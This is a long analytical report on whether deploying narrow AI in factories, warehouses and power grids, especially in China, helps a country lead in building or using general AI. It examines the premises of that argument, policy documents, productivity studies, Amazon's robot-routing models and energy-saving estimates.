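# Does deploying narrow AI in manufacturing, logistics and energy give a lead in general AI?

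## The claim, its terms and who makes it

Most artificial intelligence (AI) systems used in industry do one kind of job. One program looks for scratches on metal parts, another plans the movements of warehouse robots, and another predicts how much electricity a city will use tomorrow. Some analysts argue that a country or company with many such systems gets not only cheaper production but also money, data, infrastructure and skilled people that later help it build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. The argument comes up most often in discussions of China, which has the world's largest manufacturing base but far less computing power for AI than the United States. If the argument is right, it should also apply to Germany, Japan or South Korea, and to a single large manufacturer.

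### Narrow AI, general models and AGI

Narrow AI means AI built or adapted for one kind of task. A typical example in manufacturing is visual defect inspection. A camera photographs each product on the line, and a model trained on pictures of sound and faulty products flags the ones to remove. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, reports on a factory in Guangdong, China, where high-definition cameras send images over a 5G network for AI quality inspection. Equipment repair rates there fell by 20 percent, and the factory saves more than 1 million renminbi (about $140,000) a year.

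A comparable task in warehouses is robot routing. A large warehouse may run hundreds of mobile robots that carry shelves or bins to packing stations. Routing software uses the position of every robot and the list of open orders to assign each job to a robot and choose paths that keep the robots out of each other's way. New orders keep arriving, so the software has to recalculate constantly.

Power companies use narrow AI to forecast supply and demand, which must match on a grid at every moment even as wind and solar output changes with the weather. A forecasting model learns from past weather, output and consumption, and its predictions for the coming hours or days help operators decide which power stations to run. The Chinese government's plan for AI in energy, *Promoting the High-Quality Development of "Artificial Intelligence+" Energy* (National Development and Reform Commission, 2025),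 lists forecasts of demand and renewable output among the typical uses of AI on the grid.

A general model learns from broad data and can do many unrelated tasks. The same language model can write software, translate a contract and explain a chemistry problem. The most capable general models at a given time make up the frontier. Definitions of AGI vary more. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress and for which Luong works, defined AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. This is a much higher bar than matching people at nearly all cognitive work.

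Narrow and general AI have become harder to tell apart because many narrow systems are now built from general models. Companies such as Alibaba publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model processes information. A factory's engineers can download a small model, train it further on pictures from their own production line (called finetuning) and run it on a computer beside the line. According to Luong, this takes days, while training a model from scratch would take months.

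Such a model counts as narrow AI even though it comes from a general model, because the definition depends on the task for which someone adapted the system. Here ability has passed from the general model to the factory, but for the argument to hold, something must also pass the other way. Finetuning alone does not achieve that, because whatever the model learned from the pictures stays in the factory's copy of the weights. The general model improves only if its developer obtains the pictures, or something derived from them, and trains on it. A manufacturer may see no reason to share either.

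Developers of general models need five inputs:

- Compute, the computing power for training and running models. Luong's figures for 2025 give a sense of the distance between the two countries: xAI trained Grok 4, the largest American model in the comparison, with about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations, and Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max with about 1.5 × 10^25, some thirty times fewer.
- Data. Qwen3-Max learned from 36 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The research group Epoch AI estimates that leading US developers may use up the good public text between 2026 and 2032, and this is one reason why industrial records attract interest at all.
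- Research talent, including the engineers who keep thousands of chips working together for months when some of them are bound to fail.
- Money, which buys much of the rest.
- Electricity, which has become a bottleneck for new American data centres.

A factory with inspection cameras produces data, and it may also produce some profit and a few experienced engineers, but it does not produce advanced chips.

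### Five premises

The argument only works if several separate things are true. They are worth numbering, because critics and supporters often have different ones in mind.

1. Deployment pays. Narrow AI in factories, warehouses and power systems earns or saves more than it costs.
2. It leaves lasting assets. After the savings, something remains that keeps its value: accumulated profit, infrastructure, trained people, or deployment data, the records that an AI system produces as a by-product of real operations.
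3. Those assets help to build general AI. They add to at least one of the five inputs, in a form that developers of general models can use.
4. Rivals cannot cheaply get them another way, for example by buying similar data, simulating it, or paying for compute out of some other business.
5. They arrive soon enough to matter. An asset that takes fifteen years to mature is no help if someone builds AGI in five.

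The premises form a chain, and an example can strongly support one without supporting the next. The Guangdong factory supports premise 1, and may support premise 2 if the company keeps its images and goes on using them. It gives no evidence on premise 3, because nobody has shown that pictures of one company's parts would improve a model that also has to write software. Even a thousand factories with the same saving would together save only about $140 million a year, less than 0.2% of what Microsoft alone spent on AI infrastructure in 2025.

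The chain of premises can also hold for one asset and fail for another, so each industrial advantage has to be assessed separately. A power station built for steelworks can run a data centre without any conversion, so premise 3 is easy to accept for electricity. But China did not get its power stations by deploying narrow AI. They belong to its industrial base, meaning its factories, machines, power supply, suppliers and skilled industrial workers, most of which would exist even if no factory had ever installed an AI inspection model. Several versions of the argument count advantages that came from decades of building factories and power stations as benefits of AI deployment.

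### Building AGI and using it

A country could lead in AGI in two ways. It could have a lead in building, which means being first to create AGI or staying ahead in creating it. Or it could have a lead in using, which means gaining more output or power than other countries once AGI exists, whoever built it.

In *Inside China's mind on AI*, VandeHei (2026) makes a claim of the second sort. He puts Chinese models about half a year behind the best American ones and calls Chinese chips inferior. He also lists what China has in quantity, including power, refined minerals, robots and cheap models. He concludes that if China caught up in capabilities and chips, it could spread advanced AI through its society much faster than the United States. This conclusion is conditional on China catching up, so it doesn't address who will build AGI. Nothing in the passage suggests that robots or minerals would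 help China catch up.

The premises change if the claim is about a lead in using AGI rather than building it. Premise 3 becomes the claim that the assets help to put AGI to work, which is easier to believe of robots and power stations than the claim that they help to invent it. Premise 4 depends on how fast a rival could build its own factories, perhaps with AGI's help. Premise 5 no longer involves a race to a date, because the relevant period starts when AGI arrives. Somebody can therefore accept the argument about using AGI and reject the argument about building it, and many of the writers who warn about Chinese factories have evidence only for the argument about using it.

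According to VandeHei, American strategy assumes that the first nation to reach superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) will win everything else too. If so, the country that leads in building AI would also lead in using it, and a lead in deploying AI in factories would matter little.

### The "Two Loops" argument

Luong's *Two Loops*, which the Commission published on 23 March 2026, is the fullest statement of the case. It describes Chinese AI as a pair of feedback loops, one digital and one physical, with small models joining them.

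The digital loop begins with open models, whose weights anyone may download. Most Chinese labs release their weights and charge little for access to their best products. Developers around the world adapt the models and upload their versions, which others adapt again. By the end of 2025, the sharing platform Hugging Face held more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, more than for any Western model family. Chinese labs also build on each other's releases. DeepSeek built a smaller reasoning model on a Qwen base, which saved it the cost of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from broad data. DeepSeek says this model could beat OpenAI's o1-mini. Popular open releases also make new companies better known, which helps them hire and raise capital.

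The physical loop takes place in workplaces, where open models make it cheap for manufacturers, logistics firms and robot makers to deploy AI. Each deployment generates records of real operations, which the firm uses to improve its model. The better model can take on harder work, which generates richer records. Luong argues for a strong form of premise 4, that no amount of web scraping or artificially generated data could replace these records. The Chinese state has built institutions around the same idea. In 2020 the Communist Party's Central Committee named data a factor of production, alongside land, labour, capital and technology. In 2023 the state set up a National Data Administration, and the finance ministry issued standards that let companies record certain data as assets on their balance sheets.

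Small models connect the digital and physical loops. The digital loop produces a growing number of them, and the factories, warehouses and robots of the physical loop provide places to use them and data for refining them. Luong relies on a position paper by researchers at the chipmaker Nvidia, who argue that small models can handle most of the routine subtasks in AI agents at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost of frontier models. Because small models don't need enormous training runs or the newest chips, Luong concludes that US export controls on advanced chips slow the training of frontier models but have little effect on the physical loop.

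Only part of Luong's argument concerns AGI. Luong's firmest conclusions are about who will profit from AI in manufacturing, logistics, robotics and scientific research, and Luong says explicitly that this advantage could grow independently of the frontier race. The argument about AGI comes late in the paper and rests mainly on the opinions of Chinese scientists. Mu-ming Poo of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, for example, holds that language models must interact with the physical world before they can form an evolving picture of how it works. Researchers at Tsinghua University describe robots in which a language model interprets sensor data and plans actions, and the results of those actions refine the model. Luong infers that accumulated experience of this kind might open a path to AGI that depends less on giant training runs.

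That is a hypothesis about embodied AI, meaning AI that senses and acts through a physical body such as a robot or vehicle. It may be right, and the robot-learning experiments bear on it, but it does not cover inspection cameras or demand forecasts, which make up much of what industry deploys. Luong's own examples of adaptation also go from general models to narrow uses. ByteDance turned a Qwen model into a tool for captioning video, and Shanghai AI Lab turned another into a controller for robots. Neither example shows workplace records improving a general model.

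The paper describes other weak points. In April 2025 Tang Jie, a cofounder of the Chinese lab Z.ai, wrote in the *People's Daily* that the country's high-quality data were "fragmented and scattered" and had become a leading bottleneck for its models. This problem is central to the physical loop. The separate archives of ten thousand factories do not form a training set until somebody pools them, that is, combines their data to train one shared model. Many of those factories compete with each other, which discourages sharing. Data security law restricts sharing too, though the rules Luong describes mostly concern personal data and would restrict machine records less.

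### Schmidt's version

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, has done much to popularise a looser form of the argument. *How the U.S. Can Win the AI Race* (Schmidt, 2025) contrasts American labs that spend extraordinary sums on AGI with China, which expects the largest gains from widespread adoption. Schmidt writes that the greatest risk for the United States is "winning the AI frontier and still losing the AI era". He therefore assumes that one country can lead in building AI while another leads in adopting it, and he concedes the lead in building to the United States.

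Schmidt and Xu (2026), in *China Could Dominate the Physical AI Future*, come closer to describing a feedback loop. They argue that whichever country deploys robots faster will collect more data, which will in turn improve deployment. They report that China accounted for over 80 percent of the world's humanoid robot installations in 2025, and that Chinese cities are opening sites, including mock shops and mock care homes, where robots train and developers collect standardised data. They argue that this loop produces better robots, but don't say that it leads to AGI. They cite electric cars as a precedent, where state support drew in many firms, volume rose and costs fell. This is a good precedent for cheap motors and batteries, but has little bearing on whether a machine becomes more intelligent. They also concede that many Chinese humanoids cannot reliably do skilled work, and that American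 companies may still win through better software.

Robot counts often accompany this argument. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, reports about 2 million industrial robots at work in China and 295,000 new ones in 2024, against about 34,000 new ones in American factories. These figures measure automation, only part of which is AI. Schmidt and Xu themselves point out that for decades engineers could only program robots in advance for fixed tasks, and a welding arm that repeats one motion all day learns nothing from it.

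Surveys of AI use are no better a guide. Schmidt cites a poll in which 60 percent of Chinese employees used AI at least weekly, compared with 37 percent of American workers. Luong cites a Microsoft estimate that puts adoption in the second half of 2025 at 16.3 percent in China and 28.3 percent in the United States, though its data cover China less well. Both could be roughly right, since one is a poll of employees and the other an estimate for users in general, but neither covers industrial uses such as inspection models or grid forecasts.

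### What Chinese policy sets out to do

The policy behind most of these claims is the "AI+" initiative, which China's cabinet, the State Council, issued in August 2025. The council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) lists the country's advantages as abundant data, a complete industrial system and many settings in which to apply AI, which is close to a summary of the physical loop. It sets targets for six fields, including industry. It aims for use of "new generation" smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

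Western accounts tend to overstate what that last number covers. VandeHei describes it as AI across 90 percent of the economy, and Schmidt as 90 percent integration in key sectors. In the document, it is an adoption rate for devices and agents, and elsewhere the document counts AI-powered smartphones, home appliances and wearables as devices. A country could get a long way towards such a target by replacing its phones, without changing its factories.

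A separate plan for manufacturing, which eight government bodies drew up in December 2025 and posted in January 2026, is more exact. MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) (MIIT is the industry ministry) sets these goals for 2027:

| Goal for 2027 | Number |
|---|---|
| General large models in deep use in manufacturing | 3 to 5 |
| Industrial AI agents | 1,000 |
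| High-quality industrial datasets | 100 |
| Typical applications in wide use | 500 |
| Benchmark companies for others to copy | 1,000 |

The plan pairs large models with small ones for niche industrial settings, much as Luong describes. Its "Model-Data Resonance" programme makes the physical loop an administrative instruction: companies are to prepare the data that models need, and the data are then used to train industry models. The hundred datasets are probably the most revealing item, because they directly address Tang's complaint about scattered data. But they are meant for models for particular industries, and the plan does not specify whether any of the data would reach the developers of frontier models. The energy plan is similar but smaller, and aims for at least five specialised large models by 2027.

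### Whether China has chosen deployment instead of AGI

Analysts disagree about what these policies show about China's aims. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers. Chan said they want to use AI as a general-purpose technology across many sectors, and are competing instead on efficiency, adoption and the integration of AI into the physical world. Two other specialists, Selina Xu and Matt Sheehan, expressed the same view in a 2025 podcast of the Center for Humane Technology. Xu pointed out that the AI+ plan does not mention AGI, but acknowledged that outsiders can hardly know what China's leaders think. Sheehan added that export controls limit the number of advanced chips in China, and that a government that wanted a crash programme for AGI would not tell officials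 across the country to use those chips for hospitals and factories.

If Luong is right about small models, the argument from chip scarcity is weaker. An inspection model that runs on modest hardware beside a production line doesn't use chips that a frontier lab needs. Agents for most of the population would compete with the lab for hardware, and Sheehan granted that much depends on how many chips an AGI programme would need.

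The opposing view is that China pursues both deployment and AGI. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* describes frontier research and deployment as two pillars that officials believe reinforce each other. It traces the frontier pillar from the national AI plan of 2017, through the founding of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence in 2020, to a Shanghai programme of April 2025 that names subfields of AGI. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, made a similar argument in reply to opinion articles by Schmidt and the retired general Jack Shanahan. It shared their worry that American companies concentrate too narrowly on large language models, but objected that China has not played down its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI and backs several routes to it at once, including large language models, brain-inspired systems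 and embodied AI. CSET's *China’s Embodied AI*, a report of December 2025, finds that China supports robots and drones with built-in AI both for commercial reasons and as a path to AGI. On that reading, a factory robot serves both purposes, and China does not have to choose between them.

Part of the disagreement is over how to translate *tongyong rengong zhineng*, literally "general artificial intelligence". Luong notes that official Chinese documents use the term for broadly capable AI without equating it to human intelligence. The Jamestown Foundation translates it as AGI and counts local "general AI" programmes and contests as steps towards AGI. Some of its evidence holds under either reading, such as the Beijing institute, whose task is to build agents with core human cognitive abilities. Other evidence depends on the AGI reading, such as a contest in Inner Mongolia for applications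 of "general AI", which drew more than 120 companies and looks much more like industrial promotion than an attempt to build human-level machines. The foundation's claim that the AI+ plan made "applied AGI" a national benchmark is also an inference, based on the plan's language about agents and large models. The State Council does explicitly support basic AI theory, new model architectures and very large computing clusters, which a country would want for AGI but also for many other purposes.

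Since then the "not AGI" reading has lost some ground, at least for companies. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, interviewed a dozen specialists in September and reports that the old certainty is weakening. A leaked transcript from May 2026 shows DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, committed to AGI, and Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics adds that the lab Moonshot names the same goal. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) recounts that in November 2026 the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. People do not usually warn about a technology they think impossible, though some readers take the article as the journal's own view, not a change of policy.

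The evidence suggests that China is still pursuing AGI while it deploys AI, but does not establish that the two are equal priorities. The targets with dates and numbers in the AI+ and manufacturing plans are for adoption. Several Chinese labs and state institutes are pursuing AGI, with less compute than their American rivals.

It is also unclear how far China chose to focus on deployment. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* explains the focus as a response to constraints, due in large part to export controls, and Luong leaves open whether it reflects preference or necessity. If it reflects necessity, the policy is poor evidence that Chinese planners consider factories the better route to AGI, since they may have had no other. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, extends the point to both countries, where ideas about how AGI will develop tend to match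 the resources already available. Chinese researchers, with a deep robotics supply chain and few top chips, tend to imagine AGI developing slowly through contact with the physical world, while Americans, with plenty of chips and less manufacturing, tend to imagine software that rapidly improves itself.

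## What AI has earned in factories, warehouses and power systems

The evidence that narrow AI earns or saves more than it costs (premise 1) is weaker than one might expect. This premise looks like the safest of the five, since companies would presumably not keep paying for systems that lose money, but most published figures come from companies that sell or use the systems, and several are forecasts. The best controlled evidence comes from American manufacturing, where researchers found that AI made factories less productive at first.

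### Company figures from Chinese factories

The saving of more than 1 million yuan a year that Luong cites for the Guangdong inspection system comes from a speech by the chief marketing officer of Huawei's wireless business at a trade fair in Shanghai. *5G-A Powers All-Scenario IoT to Enable Intelligent Connections for All* (2025), Huawei's summary of the speech, does not name the factory or give the system's price or the repair rate before the cameras were installed. Without the price, we cannot tell whether the system saved money overall. If it cost 10 million yuan and wore out after eight years, savings of 1 million a year would not cover its price. Huawei also sells the kind of 5G equipment that the cameras use, so it had good reason to pick a customer for whom the system worked well.

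TCL, which makes televisions and air conditioners, has published more figures than most companies. At its plant in Huizhou, a robot guided by 3D vision plugs cables into television sets. Newsgd's *Inside China's factories, computing power is reshaping manufacturing* (2026) reports that an engineer there credits the system with helping to reach a pass rate of 99.8 percent, but the article gives no earlier rate. Rejects would have fallen by four fifths if the earlier rate was 99 percent, but by only a third if it was 99.7 percent.

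TCL forecast more than $140 million in company-wide "economic benefits" from AI in 2025, according to Gizmochina's *TCL unveils major AI breakthroughs at TIC 2025* (2025). This is a looser measure than profit because it can include time saved and output gained as well as money earned.

China Daily's *AI boosts China's smart manufacturing pivot* (2026) describes a newer TCL plant in Guangzhou, where more than 2,000 AI agents help run unstaffed production lines and inspect the air conditioners. TCL spent nearly 2 billion yuan ($297 million) on the plant, which can make 8 million units a year but will make only about 4 million in 2026. Spread over ten years, the investment comes to about 50 yuan per unit at 2026 output and 25 yuan at full output. The article also reports that Gree, a competitor, cut the staff on one assembly line from over 70 people to 20. It attributes the cut to an automation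 rate of 80 percent, but conventional robots could account for all of the reduction.

These figures may be correct, but they come from companies describing their successes, and they lack the most important comparison, which is with a similar factory that did not install AI.

### What happened in American plants

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison. Working with the US Census Bureau, the researchers added questions about AI to a compulsory survey of manufacturing plants for 2021 and linked the answers from about 28,500 plants to official records of output, staff and equipment. A second dataset followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017. In the survey, plant managers reported whether they used AI for tasks such as quality control, maintenance and logistics, and the researchers combined the answers into an index.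 Their estimates are for a rise of one standard deviation in this index, a common measure of the spread between plants. Only about 23 percent of plants used any AI.

Plants with a one-standard-deviation higher index of AI use had about 10 percent more value added, meaning the value of their output minus what they bought in. Large plants use more AI, however, and the advantage disappeared once the researchers allowed for size and industry. After they also allowed for equipment, staff education, management and age, heavier users had 1.33 percent lower total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the labour and capital that went into it.

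Plants that use AI may also differ from others in ways that no survey records, so the researchers tried a natural experiment. They compared plants whose managers named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier to using AI with plants whose managers did not. They assumed that this answer was related to productivity only through the plant's use of AI. Plants without the barrier scored about 0.08 standard deviations higher on the index, and their labour productivity was about 6 percent lower. If AI caused that whole difference, a one-standard-deviation rise in the index would cut labour productivity by more than half. The corresponding estimates are a fall of about 44 percent in total factor productivity and a drop in profits of about $11 million, roughly what an average plant earns in a year.

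The 44 percent figure applies only to plants whose use of AI depended on having the expertise, about 3 percent of the sample. These plants were less likely than average to be highly digitalised, which probably made AI harder to use. The method also divides by 0.08, which multiplies the error from any other difference between the two groups of plants by about twelve. McElheran and colleagues checked for such differences among workshops that make small custom orders and among firms with a single plant. In both cases, expertise made no significant difference to AI use or productivity. That supports their assumption, but a small hidden difference could still explain much of the 44 percent, so the direction of the estimate is more reliable than its size.

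The third comparison is between each firm and its own past, which removes the effect of anything about the firm that stays constant. The researchers assumed that almost no manufacturer used AI in 2012 and looked at how results had changed by 2017. An increase of one standard deviation in AI use was associated with a productivity loss of about 2 percent, and with lower sales and profits.

Firms that used more AI in 2017 grew faster over the next four years. One standard deviation more AI use was associated with 0.8 percent more growth in employment, in a sector that shrank by 1.5 percent, and with about 0.5 percent more growth in revenue and about 0.3 percent more in labour productivity. These gains are small next to the earlier losses. Although the two productivity measures differ, a 0.3 percent gain would recover less than a fifth of a 2 percent loss. The growth figures also leave out firms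 that closed before 2021, and the researchers warn that long-term results could be worse than their estimates. They cannot say when the average adopter sees a net gain. For American manufacturing up to 2021, the study shows that a recovery followed the losses, but not that AI had paid for itself.

The estimates imply that AI raised productivity at firms younger than about 13 years and lowered it at older ones. If the same holds elsewhere, it weakens the argument as applied to Germany or Japan, where many of the leading manufacturers are old. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) also report in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* that a plant's earlier productivity did not predict whether it used AI, so the losses do not simply reflect struggling plants turning to AI.

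However, when some plants in a company used AI, labour productivity at its other plants was about 40 percent higher. This figure comes from the same kind of natural experiment as the 44 percent loss, so its size is equally uncertain. But if the benefit is real, studies that look at one plant at a time will miss part of AI's benefit.

### Why losses come first

Economists call this pattern a J-curve, after the shape of a graph where performance dips and then rises above its starting point. "AI isn't plug-and-play," McElheran says in MIT Sloan's *The 'productivity paradox' of AI adoption in manufacturing firms*. A factory has to pay for much of the supporting work before the AI system is of much use.

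Part of that work is preparing data. An inspection model needs pictures of faulty parts with the faults marked, but a well-run line produces few of them. *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing* (Lee, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes industrial data as often noisy, incomplete or inconsistently formatted, and notes that a model trained on one machine or production line often performs poorly on another. A company may therefore have to repeat some of the work for each line.

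Reorganising production costs more. If a new inspection system rejects more parts than the human inspectors did, the next station runs short, so the factory keeps a larger stock of half-finished goods. It may also keep the old inspection line running until managers trust the new one. Some AI systems have to make mistakes to improve, for instance when software tries out different machine settings and some of them reduce output. McElheran and colleagues found signs of such adjustment in plants that adopted AI, which held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff.

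In many American factories, workers review performance figures and know the production targets, which helps them to spot problems early. Plants more than 25 years old that took up AI dropped many of these practices, apparently because of the reorganisation. The researchers calculate that this could explain about half of the productivity loss at these plants.

Training and additional technical staff add further costs. At Amazon's newest type of warehouse, in Shreveport, Louisiana, the robots require 30 percent more employees in maintenance, reliability and engineering jobs. Amazon presents this as an opportunity for its workers, which it may well be, but the extra wages reduce whatever the robots save.

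Today's AI may cause a smaller initial drop in productivity, making the J-curve shallower. The American surveys predate the spread of generative AI, and a factory can now fine-tune an open model in days. It therefore takes less time to prepare the model, and perhaps the data, but the factory still has to rearrange its production lines and persuade its staff to trust the results.

### Amazon's warehouse robots

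Amazon has more than a million warehouse robots, so it is the clearest large test of AI in logistics. *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper by Amazon's robotics researchers, describes four models that learn by predicting what robots will do next, much as language models learn by predicting the next word.

The researchers represent a warehouse floor as a network of locations joined by permitted moves. A model receives each robot's position, direction and destination, and whether the robot is carrying something. The most accurate version also receives the robot's last five states and actions and the positions of its 30 nearest neighbours. The model predicts the robot's next action, such as moving forward, turning, picking up a shelf or waiting. A separate program works out where that action would leave the robot, and the model predicts again from the new position. Repeating these steps forecasts how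 traffic on the floor will develop.

To test the models, the researchers held back seven days of records from seven warehouse floors and had each model forecast 60 seconds ahead. They measured the average distance between the predicted and real paths, after adjusting for differences in timing. They also compared the predicted and real shares of time that robots lost to congestion.

| Model | Parameters | Robot-hours of training data | Error in position | Error in congestion delay |
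|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric (each robot and its surroundings) | 97 million | 5 million | 8.7 m | 3% |
| Graph-floor (the floor as a network) | 13 million | 2 million | 10.8 m | 14% |
| Robot-floor (each robot plus the whole floor) | 840 million | 0.7 million | 16.1 m | 10% |
| Image-floor (the floor as a picture) | 900 million | 3 million | 25.0 m | 187% |

The two largest models had the largest errors in position. The researchers conclude that giving every robot a view of the whole floor wastes a model's capacity, because traffic jams form through contact between neighbouring robots. They caution that the models' different sizes make them hard to compare directly.

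These tests measure how well the models predict traffic, not how much money they save. The often-quoted saving comes from Amazon's announcement of DeepFleet, where the company forecast that the model would improve its robot fleet's travel time by 10 percent. Amazon does not name the routing software it used for comparison or explain how it arrived at the number.

Even if confirmed, the 10 percent improvement would apply only to the time robots spend travelling. If the robots' travel made up a tenth of the cost of handling an order, the saving would be about 1 percent of that cost, which would still be a lot of money at Amazon's scale. Amazon could also take the benefit as faster delivery, or by running the same warehouse with fewer robots.

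In theory, the savings could be larger in road transport. Altiorem's *Energy and AI*, a summary of a 2025 report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), gives fuel savings of 2 to 10 percent for software that helps drivers use less fuel and 10 to 20 percent for autonomous trucks. If widely adopted, AI could cut road freight's energy use by about 4 percent by 2035.

### Estimates for energy

Power companies keep spare power stations ready in case demand is higher than predicted, or wind and sunshine are weaker. If AI makes these forecasts more accurate, the companies can keep fewer stations on standby. AI can also detect faults in equipment before it breaks down.

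The most widely quoted estimates of what this is worth come from the IEA, which advises governments on energy. It calculates that the electricity sector could save up to $110 billion a year by widely adopting existing AI applications. IEA staff, writing in the journal RiEnergia, attribute this sum to the operation and maintenance of power plants and give 2035 as the date. For comparison, the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts the largest technology companies' capital expenditure in 2025 at more than $400 billion.

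The IEA also estimates that AI and sensors could free up to 175 gigawatts of capacity on existing transmission lines. A power line heats up as it carries more current, so operators usually set a fixed limit that is safe on a hot, still day. Sensors can detect when wind or cold weather is cooling the line, and software can then calculate how much more current it can safely carry. This saves money if it replaces building new lines, but the 175 gigawatts are capacity and should not be counted as income.

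The IEA also estimates that using AI to pinpoint grid faults can shorten power cuts by 30 to 50 percent (e-mc2.gr, *AI Surge Could Mean Grid Strain or Gain, Depending on Policy*). It estimates that wide use of AI in industry could save as much energy each year as Mexico consumes (Energy Digital, *IEA: AI's Rising Power Demand Sparks Global Energy Debate*).

The savings estimates all depend on companies adopting AI widely, which they have not done so far. In its 2026 follow-up, the IEA found that the energy industry's adoption of AI remained slow and fragmented, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. The $110 billion is therefore an upper estimate of what power companies could save, and weak evidence of what they have saved.

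Reported results from working sites are hard to attribute to AI. China Daily reports that AI manages 50,000 square metres of solar panels and a set of large batteries at TCL's Guangzhou plant, and that the site saves the equivalent of more than 2,000 tonnes of coal a year. By a rough calculation, panels covering that area in southern China would generate about 10 gigawatt-hours a year, and a coal power station would burn about 3,000 tonnes of coal to produce the same amount. The panels could account for the entire saving without any AI. To measure what the AI adds, TCL would have to run the same panels and batteries for a time under ordinary controls.

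### Who keeps the savings

Suppose a manufacturer has revenue of 100 and costs of 96, so its profit is 4, and AI cuts its costs by 2 percent, to 94.08. If prices hold, profit rises by almost half, to 5.92. But if competitors make the same saving and competition passes all of it on to customers through lower prices, revenue from the same goods falls to 98.08 and profit is 4 again. If only half the saving goes to customers, profit is 4.96.

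A manufacturer that doesn't adopt AI while its competitors do has to sell at the lower price with its old costs, and its profit falls to 2.08. It therefore has good reason to adopt AI even if its profit ends up no higher than before, so the spread of AI through an industry is poor evidence that AI has made the industry richer.

Chinese manufacturers have had little power to keep their prices from falling. Producer prices fell year on year in every month from October 2022 to the end of 2025, according to China's National Bureau of Statistics. In May 2025 the carmaker BYD cut the prices of 22 models by up to 34 percent, and several competitors followed. The car industry's profit margin was 4.3 percent in 2024, according to the China Passenger Car Association, down from 5 percent in 2023 and close to that of the manufacturer in the example. Weak demand and too many factories explain much of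 this, and the figures don't measure how much of any saving from AI reached customers. But they suggest that for many Chinese manufacturers a profit of 4 is a better guess than 5.92.

Companies that sell AI to factories face similar pressure. According to Luong's figures for January 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 cost about a quarter as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and scored the same on a capability index. Luong attributes such low prices partly to Chinese customers' reluctance to pay for software. The low prices leave model developers with less profit.

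A company with a strong brand or a product that others cannot copy can keep more of the saving, because it does not have to match every price cut. A company can also earn more by selling more. If the manufacturer in the example passed on its whole saving and sold 10 percent more goods as a result, its profit would rise to 4.4. In the American study, firms that aimed to grow through new products and new markets had smaller early losses from AI, while a strategy of low prices did not significantly reduce those losses. TCL reports that its air-conditioner sales in Europe rose 30 percent in the first half of 2026, but hot weather or lower prices could have caused that as easily as AI.

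In many countries, a regulator sets a power grid company's charges according to its costs, so the company can often keep any savings only until the next review. After that, households and businesses pay less for electricity.

AI can benefit society even where it adds nothing to company profits, because the savings may go to customers. A country that hopes to turn industrial AI into a lead in general AI gains more when those customers are domestic. Cheaper electricity lowers costs for all domestic businesses, including AI developers. But when a Chinese factory uses its savings to cut the price of an exported air conditioner, the money goes to a household in France or Britain.

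## When data gathered in use becomes a lasting advantage

Competition can force a factory to pass its savings on to customers, but the factory keeps its data. This makes premise 2, that deployment leaves lasting assets, look stronger for data than for profit. Data is a lasting asset only if it keeps improving something and rivals cannot soon do as well without it. The natural first test is whether the data improves performance on the task that produced it, such as whether pictures of faulty parts lead to better inspection of the same kind of part. Improving a model at other tasks, which premise 3 requires, is harder.

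### What a factory learns and what it keeps

The idea that producers learn by producing is much older than AI. In the 1950s Robert Solow and other economists showed that the accumulation of machines alone could not explain the growth in output over the previous two centuries, so technological progress had to account for the rest. Geanakoplos explains in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics* that their model treated this progress as arriving simply with time, like Moore's Law. Arrow (1962), in *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing*, tied it to experience instead. One of his examples was aircraft, where the labour needed to build one more airframe of a given type was proportional to N^(-1/3), where N is the number already built. Each doubling of N cut the labour by about a fifth.

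Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, found that aircraft makers' experience lost value over time and that only some of it carried over to the next generation of an aircraft.

Digital records do not fade in this way, but they can become outdated when the factory changes. *Empowering Manufacturers with Privacy-Preserving AI Tools* (Ji, Shorland and colleagues, 2025) describes software that counts food crystals in microscope images. During the work, the manufacturer bought a new microscope camera, which raised the resolution from 1280 × 1024 to 2048 × 1536 pixels. The method that worked on the old images did not suit the new ones, so the researchers had to develop another.

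Unlike most assets, data are also not used up when someone uses them. Any number of factories can train a model on the same million pictures at once, whereas only one can run a given forklift. Economists call such goods non-rival. In *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, Jones and Tonetti (2019) build a growth model on this property, using self-driving cars as the main example. In the simple version, a company's output is D^η × L, where D is the data it can use, L is labour, and η (eta) measures how much data matter. Each car trip produces data, so more output means more data, which in turn raises output.

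The argument about industrial AI relies on this feedback loop, and the model can be used to estimate its strength. Suppose η is 0.1 and a company gains access to twice as much data for each unit of output. The direct effect raises output by 7 percent. The extra output generates more records, which raise output again, but each round adds much less than the one before, for a total increase of 8 percent. If η is 0.5, the direct effect is 41 percent and the total is 100 percent. The loop therefore adds very little if data play only a small part in what a company produces.

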